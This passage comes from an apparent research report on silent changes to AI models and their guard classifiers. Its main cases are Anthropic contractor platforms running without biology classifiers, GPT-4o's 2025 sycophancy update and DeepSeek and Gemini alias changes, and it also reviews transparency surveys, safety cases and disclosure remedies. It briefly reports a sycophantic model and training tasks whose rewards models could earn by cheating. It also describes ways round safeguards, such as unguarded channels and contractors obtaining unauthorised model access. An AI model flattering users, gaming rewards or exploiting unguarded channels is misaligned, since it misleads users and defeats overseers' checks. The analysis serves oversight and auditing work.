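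The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no record of a harmful request reached a reviewer. The fault was hard to notice because a platform whose classifier reports nothing looks the same as one where nobody asks anything dangerous. Sending the platform a test message that the classifier was known to block would have revealed the problem.

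This was a gap in coverage, not drift. The classifier could have passed every regression test while the platforms were not using it. Outsiders could not have found the gap by testing the public service, which was a different channel. The methods in the previous section detect changes in a service over time, but this fault was present from the beginning.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the period, in effect using it as a scoring classifier. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

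| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate attempts to test the models' safety | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

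That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web's account gives no miss rate. Staff could check only what the model had flagged. An independent sample of the unflagged transcripts would help, though it would need to be very large to find something rare. The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the raw conversations, not just the classifier's logs.

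The gap also undermined an earlier safety assessment. Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) while the classifiers were still off, and now says it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this revision is in section 4.6.1 of the August report, in the part on chemical and biological weapons.

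The August report also raised the current rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but for a different reason. In its system card for Fable 5.1, a successor model, Anthropic attributes that increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The February revision is more troubling because it corrects a judgement about safeguards that readers had reason to think were in place everywhere.

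Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after it closed. In the meantime, it wrote in the June system card for Fable 5 that blocking classifiers for chemical and biological harm had accompanied all of its recent frontier models. That was true of the public service, but readers could not have known about the exception.

The Next Web also describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biology content. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

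### GPT-4o and Gemini in the spring of 2025

Two older cases show that a product name, or even a dated identifier, can stop reliably indicating how a model behaves. Neither involved a known change to a guard classifier, and the models are long out of date.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt two days later and began to restore the previous version on 28 April. Within a few days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and then the old model again.

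OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A regression test can only detect failures that somebody thought to test for, and users found this one first. OpenAI had not announced the change prominently because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had included too little detail.

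On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and redirected requests for the previous preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to the new one. Google announced the redirect and told developers that they did not need to do anything to get the improved model.

This was worse for reproducibility than moving an ordinary alias, because a name ending in a date looks like a snapshot. Someone who ran a test on 10 May and recorded the full identifier would have attributed the results to a model that the identifier no longer pointed to. The difference could matter for safety, because the Gemini 2.5 Pro versions from that spring varied widely in *It's the Thought that Counts*.

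### Changes that nobody announces

Disclosed incidents prove that these failures happen, but not how often, because nobody outside the companies can count the undisclosed ones. Anthropic says in its *Voluntary commitments* that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, in response to how people use its models. The announced changes to Fable 5 are therefore a minimum, and there may have been no others or dozens of small adjustments.

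The published cases are also a biased sample. Users complain when a guard refuses a harmless request, but they rarely complain when it fails to block a harmful one, especially if they benefit from the failure. Public pressure therefore tends to expose guards that have become too strict. The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 drew protests within hours because people had read about it, while the missing biology classifiers went undisclosed for more than a year.

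User complaints are not very reliable evidence even that filters have become stricter. In August 2026, some users of Google's Gemini app reported that its filters had tightened. Google may have changed a classifier, but people who get an unexpected refusal are more likely to post about it than people who don't, so the reports are mainly a reason to run a proper test.

Companies also differ in how much they publish. Most of the recent incidents described here come from Anthropic, and The Next Web points out that no competitor has published anything comparable about failures of its own safeguards. These disclosures don't show that Anthropic's safeguards fail more often, because a company with no disclosed incidents may have better controls, may have looked less carefully, or may have chosen to say nothing.

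Anthropic's August report is candid but leaves things out. Before publishing it, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review the draft. The review, which Anthropic published, criticised the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. That incident may have had nothing to do with classifiers, but its omission shows that the public record lacks information that a reviewer with internal access considered important.

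A company also can't disclose faults it has not found. Anthropic wrote that its discovery of the coverage gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

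## Surveys of company documents: whether an evaluation can be tied to the system being served

Anthropic published enough about Claude Fable 5 for a careful reader to work out which safeguards applied on most dates. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall reviewed what other companies publish to see how much outsiders can learn about those companies' services. They did not study how the models behave. They found many safety reports, but outsiders could not verify that any company's reports matched the system its customers use.

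### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The August 2026 Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It consists of 29 questions about each company's version names, changelogs, chatbot, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, settings for repeatable output and support for outside monitoring. One person answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 items of evidence with their dates and exact wording. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

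The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). But the total is a poor measure of whether a reader can tie an evaluation to a service. The six questions about retiring old models are worth up to 12 points, because three of them are scored on a number of days and carry up to 3 points each. Matching an API response to a safety evaluation is worth only one point. A company could therefore raise its score considerably by giving long notice of retirements, without making any evaluation easier to trace.

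The answers to individual questions are more informative.

| What an outsider can find | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Changelog entries about safety-relevant changes | 2 |
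| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 (in part) |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that system | 0 |

Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but mostly use it for new models and prices. According to the paper's text, four of the nine also describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, but the score printed beside that count is 3/9. Readers can check the exact figure in the released scoring data.

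Only two companies report safety-relevant changes, such as changes to refusals or safety filters. The question about these changes is the only one of the 29 that directly mentions filters, so its result bears most closely on guard classifiers.

Chatbots are harder to trace than APIs. Seven of the companies run a chatbot, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

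### From a system card to an API response

Abraham and Bucknall also tried to trace each company's latest safety evaluation to the model now in service. They checked whether the document named a unique identifier, whether the API still accepted it, and whether the document described the tests well enough for someone else to repeat them. They could not establish a complete chain of custody for any of the nine companies.

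Even when a company publishes a lot, it may be impossible to tie its evaluations to the system being served. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, including `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API, however, offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card does not connect the two sets of names. An auditor who tests that snapshot and gets a worse score than the published one can't tell whether the model has changed or the published score was for a different model. A sentence in the card matching the variants to the snapshots would have resolved this.

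Anthropic came closest to identifying what it had tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to fixed weights. For some dangerous capabilities, though, the card reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the score does not describe the model that customers use.

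Anthropic still received no point for matching an API response to an evaluation, a criterion the paper defines in two ways. Under the first definition, an outsider only needs to be able to connect the response to the right evaluation using public information. Anthropic arguably meets this for Opus 4.7, because a reader can look up the identifier and find the card that covers it. The paper's analysis uses a stricter definition, under which an outsider must be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifier configuration are the ones evaluated. No company meets this one, because the model name in an API response is only the company's own statement.

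The stricter test is the right one for any safety claim that depends on a guard. After Claude Fable 5's classifiers changed, a reader could use the model's name to find the correct system card and still rely on results for an earlier guard.

### One DeepSeek name, ten releases

DeepSeek has offered the API name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases under that name in nineteen months, all documented in DeepSeek's public notes. But if a paper reports a safety test of `deepseek-chat` without a date, readers can't tell which release the test covers.

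The count probably ends in December 2025. DeepSeek (2026) reassigned the name again, to the new V4-Flash model, on 24 April 2026 and announced that it would withdraw the name three months later.

Soon after developers switched to V4-Flash, DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731. It had the same architecture and size as the preview version, but DeepSeek had redone its post-training, the stage that largely determines how a model responds to requests and what it refuses. DeepSeek upgraded only the API and left the models in its app and on its website unchanged, so a safety test run in the app at that point would not have covered the new API model.

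By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was using the name `deepseek-flash`, which has no version number or date. The same entry lists safety among the components that work with the model in the app. A safety test of the app therefore measures more than the model, which is another reason not to apply its results to the API.

### The same model at different hosts

Customers can also use many models through hosts, companies that run models made by others. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven: Amazon's AWS Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. They found that the same model name could refer to different services.

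| Difference | Example | Consequence for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have | A request that gets an answer from OpenAI may fail on Azure |
| Numerical precision | Together states that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format; Groq does not disclose its precision | The same weights may give different answers |
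| Retirement | Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026; Bedrock listed it until 10 September | The model remained available from one company for 143 days after the other had withdrawn it |
| Retirement | Cohere retired `command-r-03-2024` on 15 September 2025; Bedrock kept it until 19 August 2026 | The gap was about eleven months |

The filter matters most for safety claims because it adds a guard that the developer's own tests may not have included. Tests on OpenAI's API could therefore overestimate how often Azure gives harmful answers and underestimate how often it wrongly refuses requests. Kübler and colleagues found that differences in precision can also change answers.

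Late retirement can help researchers. Someone who wanted to rerun a study of Claude 3 Haiku in the summer of 2026 could still try Bedrock, but they would need to check that Amazon's filters and settings did not affect the result.

Hosts received a separate score out of four. Six scored three and Fireworks scored two, but the examples are more useful than the scores. Only Together disclosed numerical precision, so Groq must have earned its three points on the other questions, including one about immutable identifiers. Yet Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq automatically redirects requests for older Llama model names to newer models.

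### Versions identified by their contents

Replicate has the strongest system in the sample. It identifies each version of a model by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change even slightly. Replicate keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the hash can request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this proves companies could tie an evaluation to a deployed version if they chose to. Together's disclosure of precision likewise shows that a host can publish such details for each model.

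The argument is convincing for the packaged model. But a hash covers only the files used to calculate it, so it would not reveal a change to a guard classifier that runs separately. Customers must also trust the host to run the version it names, because they can't calculate a model's hash from its answers. Independent proof would need an additional check, such as the hardware attestation that Cai and colleagues favoured.

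A hash also doesn't reveal the contents of the files, so a company could publish one for a package containing its classifier and threshold without giving attackers either. Outsiders would know from a new hash that something in the package had changed.

### Terms that may restrict testing

Outsiders can make up for some missing documents by testing a service themselves, but the terms of six of the nine companies may restrict such testing. Cohere explicitly prohibits use for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. Together, one of the hosts, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

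The count of six includes one outright ban and five clauses whose effect is uncertain. A university team that publishes a safety test isn't building a rival product, and researchers have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models many times and published the results. Competitors run a greater risk. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports described benchmarking as one of the concerns.

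Companies that disclose more also do not always have better terms. Cohere has the highest percentage score on the Scorecard, slightly above OpenAI's, because the questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Abraham and Bucknall found only the terms of DeepSeek, Meta and AI21 acceptable, and all three companies scored below the mean.

### Missing documents and actual changes

A missing document is not evidence that a company changed anything. OpenAI may have tested exactly the GPT-5 snapshot it released, and Groq may run gpt-oss-120b at the same precision as Together. Chauvin and colleagues found no change on the OpenAI endpoints they monitored, although OpenAI had given outsiders no way to verify that stability. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score reflects a lack of verifiable disclosure, not misconduct.

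A detailed changelog also doesn't prove that a company recorded every change. The Scorecard therefore can't measure how often companies make silent updates, only how well an outsider could rule one out.

The results also depend on how thoroughly one person searched. When no company met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples in documentation, archived pages and system-card appendices. Meta's low score is less certain than the others, because its API was open only as a preview or to people on a waiting list for part of the study. All the scores will go out of date as companies revise their documents.

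### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, gives companies better marks for recording changes, mainly because its criteria cover less of what the records contain. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to effects on society. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, whereas the Scorecard has no such check.

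Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

All 13 companies had a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models. Wan and colleagues note that without such a protocol, customers may struggle to understand changes or to make sure they are using the right version.

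Abraham and Bucknall cite the Index as evidence that disclosure after deployment is one of the industry's weakest areas. That is true of data on how people use the models (25% on average) and on the models' impact (29%). But change logs and versioning fall under "release", which averaged 69%, among the highest. "Post-deployment monitoring", which covers matters such as bug bounties and incident reports, averaged 43%, slightly above the overall mean. None of these averages measures how often companies report a change to a classifier.

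The two surveys also differ on safety results. The Index found that only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. The Scorecard credits seven companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, with numerical safety metrics. The two findings are compatible because the Index applied a stricter condition and covered flagship models chosen in May 2025, while the Scorecard used later documents.

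Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation. It also released the weights of its flagship model, so a researcher can keep a copy and run the tests on it. IBM is not among the Scorecard's nine companies.

### Changes to safety frameworks

Companies also revise their safety frameworks, which set out how they will test models for catastrophic risks and what they will do about the results. These frameworks can determine when a changed model needs new tests. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how well companies tell readers about such revisions. There is no doubt that these changes happened, because readers can save a document and compare its versions line by line, which they can't do with a hosted model.

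Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, along with nine related documents, and traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn about the change and its direction.

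Four of the twelve pairs were xAI's, and xAI had published no account of any of them. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| Treatment in the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentions the commitment or its general type, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Does not mention it | 118 | 30% |

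Zhu's main measure, the silent revision rate, is 64% if partly announced changes count as silent and 30% if they don't. The lower figure is closer to what most people would mean by "unannounced". The two figures fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments, and including these in the total lowers the share to 48%.

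Companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely, so the difference comes mostly from vague descriptions.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that bears directly on version drift. Under the footnote, models made by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing a model below the framework's "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. A provider could make such changes to a model while keeping its name. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog did not mention the footnote.

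Anthropic's framework had required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The February 2026 version replaced this rule with risk reports every three to six months. The announcement described the new schedule but did not mention that the old rule had been removed.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, avoids such omissions, though readers must still work out which edits matter. Anthropic published one for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list, but not for the February revision, which made 86 material changes. In one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, but the written summaries did not properly identify two of them.

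The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies studied. When two other Claude models coded whether a company had announced a change, their agreement with Zhu's final codes was below the level researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions. However, the overall rates were similar, at 52% and 55% for the two models and 58% for Zhu on the same sample.

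Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta's replacement for version 1.1 of its framework, which dates from March 2025, contained two material changes. One narrowed the framework's scope by removing the words covering models that only match the most capable existing ones.

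## What silent change does to audits and safety cases, and the proposed remedies

Outsiders can rarely confirm from company documents that the tested system is the one in service. This matters most when someone relies on the test to approve a release, certify a company's practices or build a product. A published safety case makes the step from the tested system to the one in service explicit enough to examine.

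### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete argument for an imaginary developer. The developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer trains it to refuse, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report jailbreaks. The main claim is that with these safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of harm above a set threshold.

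To support this claim, a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how much time each attacker spends evading the safeguards. An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to *r* requests, would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, and must spend *E*(*r*) days evading the safeguards. The chance of success that the novice would have reached after *r*/*Q* days now takes

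*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

Many novices will give up before then. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long novices keep trying.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice needs 20 days to make 100 requests at five a day, plus 60 days to evade the safeguards. Suppose also that half of all attempts last at least 20 days, and that the number still going halves every 20 days after that. One attempt in 16 then reaches day 80. If a weaker safeguard cuts the evasion time to 40 days, novices need only 60 days in total, and one attempt in eight lasts that long. Cutting the evasion time by a third therefore doubles the share of attempts that last long enough.

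The full argument has more than a dozen numbered claims. These five show how the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The harmful requests represent what real attackers would ask (C2.2.1.2) | Expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones (C2.2.1.3) | Only the patching schedule differs, in a way that experts consider harmless |
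| The red team is more skilled than a typical novice (C2.2.1.4) | The developer hires for skill and pays for success |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month (C2.1) | Its written policies |
| The safeguards stay in place or improve (C3) | The developer's policies, and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

C2.2.1.3 extends the red team's results to the system in service, and C3 extends them to later points in time. Without both, the results apply only to the system the red team attacked.

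Some safety cases don't need these claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates arguments based on mitigations from "inability" arguments that a model can't do the dangerous thing at all. Testing a model without its guard provides no evidence that the guard works, but an inability argument based on that testing still holds if the guard changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its cyber evaluators use models with reduced safeguards for this reason, while its generally released models ship with classifiers.

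### Three ways to break the link

The guard classifier may change after the test. In the example, the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so the guard that the red team attacked on Monday has been replaced by Tuesday. Clymer and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the safeguards will stay as good or get better. But a patch that blocks one jailbreak can make another work again (a negative flip), and the example includes no evidence that the developer checks each patch for this. The developer relies instead on a red team that keeps attacking throughout deployment and a promise to fix problems within a month. That is a reasonable defence if the red team always attacks the current guard.

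Some traffic may also bypass the guard. The evidence for C3 concerns whether outsiders would remove the safeguards, but an internal software flag switched off the biology classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. If a guard stops 99% of the harmful requests that reach it but 1% of traffic bypasses it, the share of harmful requests that get through nearly doubles, from 1% to 1.99%, assuming that attackers use all channels equally. An attacker who finds the unguarded channel gets everything through. Regularly sending every channel a harmless test message that the guard should always block would give better evidence for C3.

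A change to the scoring classifier can also invalidate the argument. The developer in the example grades each answer the red team obtains from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). If an updated grader gives 0.3 to answers that used to get 0.6, attackers will seem to need more time to get useful help. *E*(*r*) then rises and the estimated risk falls, though the safeguards are no stronger. A developer who trusted the new estimate might weaken a safeguard that was only just strong enough.

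Real safety arguments also mix claims that depend on classifiers with claims that don't. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report builds its argument about misalignment from eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The fifth is that certain catastrophic harms are likely to be mitigated, and the measures the report describes include blocking classifiers inside the company. If one of those classifiers changed, a reader would need to reconsider the fifth claim but not the first.

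### What ten updates do to a safety claim

If each unreviewed update has a 5% chance of causing a material regression, independently of the others, the chance that ten updates cause none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Risk per update | No regression after 10 updates | After 50 | After a year of daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
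| 1% | 90% | 61% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 69% |

If a review before release caught four out of five regressions, the risk of releasing a regression would drop from 5% to 1% per update, and the chance of releasing ten updates without one would rise from 60% to 90%.

Updates are usually not independent, because the same team makes them all with the same tools and test suite, so a blind spot in the suite affects every one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company has a sound process, with a 1% risk of regression per update, and a 10% chance that it has a bad one, with a 41% risk. The average risk per update is still 5%, but the chance of ten clean updates is 81%, compared with 60% if the updates were independent. If the process is bad, though, at least one regression in ten updates is almost certain. An auditor would learn more by finding out which process the company has than by testing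 one more version.

The formula also treats every update alike. A company that rushes out several patches during an attack probably takes more risk with each than it does in a quiet month. Ten changes that are each too small to count as material may be material together. But a later update may also repair an earlier regression, so the current version can be sound even if a previous one was not.

### What an auditor can certify

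An auditor can certify that a particular configuration, accessed through particular channels, produced certain results between two dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) follows this approach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report's assessment window was 16 February to 16 March 2026, and it covers the most capable internal models the companies shared at that time.

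How long such a finding remains useful depends more on the number of updates than on the time elapsed. If a reader wants at least a 90% chance that no material regression has occurred, and each update carries a 5% risk of one, the finding lasts for two updates. Two updates could take a year at a company that rarely changes its guard, or two days for the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example. The launch version of Claude Fable 5's cyber guard was in public use for three days. The automatic expiry that Brundage and colleagues propose could therefore take effect on a fixed date or after a stated number of guard updates, whichever comes first.

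Publication takes time too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Those judgements were about 16 weeks old when they were published. Because the text gives the July date, a careful reader would know not to apply them to November's models.

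An auditor can also certify parts of a company's process, which tend to change less often than its classifiers. The auditor could usefully certify that the company logs every change to a guard, tests each new version on a fixed set of cases before release, and can restore the previous version within an hour. These practices make an undetected regression less likely, but they don't prove that the current guard is good.

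### What happens to companies that build on an API

A company that builds a product on another company's model has a harder task than an auditor, because its safety claims have to remain true every day. Suppose a health service uses a commercial model and relies on the provider's guard to block requests for methods of self-harm. The service runs its regression tests whenever it changes a prompt or switches models, so a silent update to the provider's guard doesn't trigger them.

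Running the tests on a schedule solves part of the problem. If the tests run weekly and updates can come at any time, a regression will go undetected for three and a half days on average. If the service handles 10,000 requests a day, the changed guard will have processed about 35,000 by then. Daily tests cut that to 5,000.

Once the company finds a regression, it usually can't restore the old guard, because the provider controls it. It can complain, switch models, take the feature offline or put its own filter in front. If that filter has open weights and runs on the company's own machines, nobody else can change it. Suppose the provider's guard misses 10% of harmful requests, the company's filter misses 20%, and the two fail independently. Together they miss 2%. If an update doubles the provider's miss rate, the combined rate rises to 4%, compared with 20% for the provider's guard alone.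 In practice the two will often fail on the same oddly worded requests, so the real benefit is smaller.

The company also needs to know whether its contract covers the guard. A promise that a model snapshot won't change is of little use to the health service if the guard can still change. If the contract required notice of guard changes, even without details, the company would at least know when to rerun its tests.

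### The case for fast, unannounced updates

Developers have a good reason not to freeze their guards. When an attacker publishes a new jailbreak, others can use it until the developer patches the guard. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk crossed the threshold after three months if the developer did nothing. An audit rule that froze the guard for six months would have made the system less safe than an unaudited one.

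Detailed notices can also help attackers. When a company announces that its classifier now blocks a certain technique, attackers learn that the technique worked before the change, and it may still work on a competitor's product. They also learn which category of harm to target if the company announces that it has relaxed its filtering there.

These are good arguments against freezing guards and publishing their details, but they don't justify hiding the fact that a guard has changed. A provider could assign each configuration a code that identifies it without describing it, and return that code with every response so that researchers could tell when they had tested different guards. If the code is a hash of the classifier and its threshold, the provider should mix in a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise, someone with a copy of the classifier could try thresholds until the hash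 matched. The provider could later reveal the secret number to an auditor, who could check that the code matched the configuration in the company's records.

Attackers would learn from a new code when to start probing again. This drawback is small, because they can already find out by resending a few old jailbreaks every hour.

Under delayed disclosure, a provider could tell auditors immediately what changed in a guard and publish the details after, say, 90 days. Security researchers commonly use a similar delay to give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. Once the details were public, researchers could interpret old results properly. Until then, people who rely on the service would have only the code, so this remedy helps the scientific record more than it helps a company choosing a model this week.

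Another reply is to test the update process as well as the current version. An auditor could sample past updates and run the versions before and after each one on the same cases, with the same scoring classifier. If 59 sampled updates show no material regression, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of updates cause one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

This method has limits for a guard that changes every day. For a 95% chance of a year without a regression, the risk per update could be no more than 0.014%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 21,000 consecutive updates without a failure. No developer could offer such evidence, so no safety case for a fast-changing guard should claim that regressions won't happen.

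A developer can more realistically promise that regressions won't last. Suppose 1% of daily updates cause one. If the developer finds and reverses each within a day, the guard is degraded for about four days a year. If it takes 30 days, the guard is degraded for about 95. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a misuse attempt takes more than two weeks, and a novice can use at most three answers a day, so a one-day lapse would give that novice very little. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails for harms that need only a few answers. For those harms, a developer might have to delay patches until it has tested them.

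### Safety cases and change plans that allow for updates

A dynamic safety case builds this reasoning into the document. Each claim has a measurement and a limit, and when the measurement crosses the limit, the developer must treat the claim as unsupported until someone has investigated. The claim that safeguards stay in place could depend on the hourly test message, and the claim about evasion time on the red team's continuing work. Clymer and colleagues don't call their own example a dynamic safety case, but they describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and their policies work in much the same way.

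The approach suits guards well because it allows the guard to change. Its weakness is that the developer usually takes the measurements and decides what to do about an alarm. Anthropic, for example, has reported that its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives. Some of those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A dynamic safety case needs a rule about who may dismiss an alarm, and a record of each dismissal that an auditor can read.

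US medical-device regulation offers a way to settle such rules in advance. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

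A plan for a guard classifier might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Example for a guard |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new jailbreaks; moving the threshold between 0.40 and 0.50 |
| Test before release | No failures on 500 requests that the guard must always block; false refusals up by no more than one percentage point |
| Instrument | One frozen scoring classifier for all comparisons |
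| If a test fails | Keep the previous version |
| Outside the plan | Removing a category of harm; exempting a channel; changing the fallback model |

Under such a plan, the developer could patch a jailbreak on the same day but would still have to explain itself before exempting a platform from screening. This seems the most promising model for guards, although attackers, unlike tumours, adapt to avoid detection and will look for whatever the 500 requests leave out. The plan would therefore need new test cases regularly, and someone other than the developer should choose some of them. An authority would also need to approve the plan and check compliance.

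Developers can impose this kind of discipline when they choose to. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could return. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Although these were training tasks rather than guards, the result suggests that many faults can build up in a system that changes faster than anyone can check it.

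### Triggers for disclosure and new tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for all providers. They want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
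| Drift | A change in behaviour beyond a set limit across a large collection of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to a classifier, system prompt, routing policy, retrieval system, set of tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger matters most for guards. It applies to every change in a classifier, whatever its measured effect, so a provider can't avoid it by deciding that a change is unimportant. A guard that changes daily would produce 365 entries a year, most of them trivial. A monthly list of private version numbers with their dates would take little effort and give researchers most of the benefit.

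The other two triggers depend on measurements, so they have the same weakness as overall averages in regression tests. In a safety test with 20 equal categories of harm, a fall in refusals from 90% to 40% in one category would lower the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to set off a five-point trigger. Each category therefore needs its own limit, and the provider has to keep the scoring classifier frozen.

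Abraham and Bucknall recognise that providers could tune their systems to the reference tests while the systems' behaviour drifts elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders a private set, and concede that neither would remove the problem. They also leave open which behaviours should count and where to set the limits, and those choices will decide how much the scheme achieves.

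One proposed remedy is a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, which would help outsiders check compliance by protecting researchers from contract terms that restrict testing. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set time. Notice after the test would be better than notice before it, since a provider with advance warning could give the tester special treatment.

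### Current duties in the European Union

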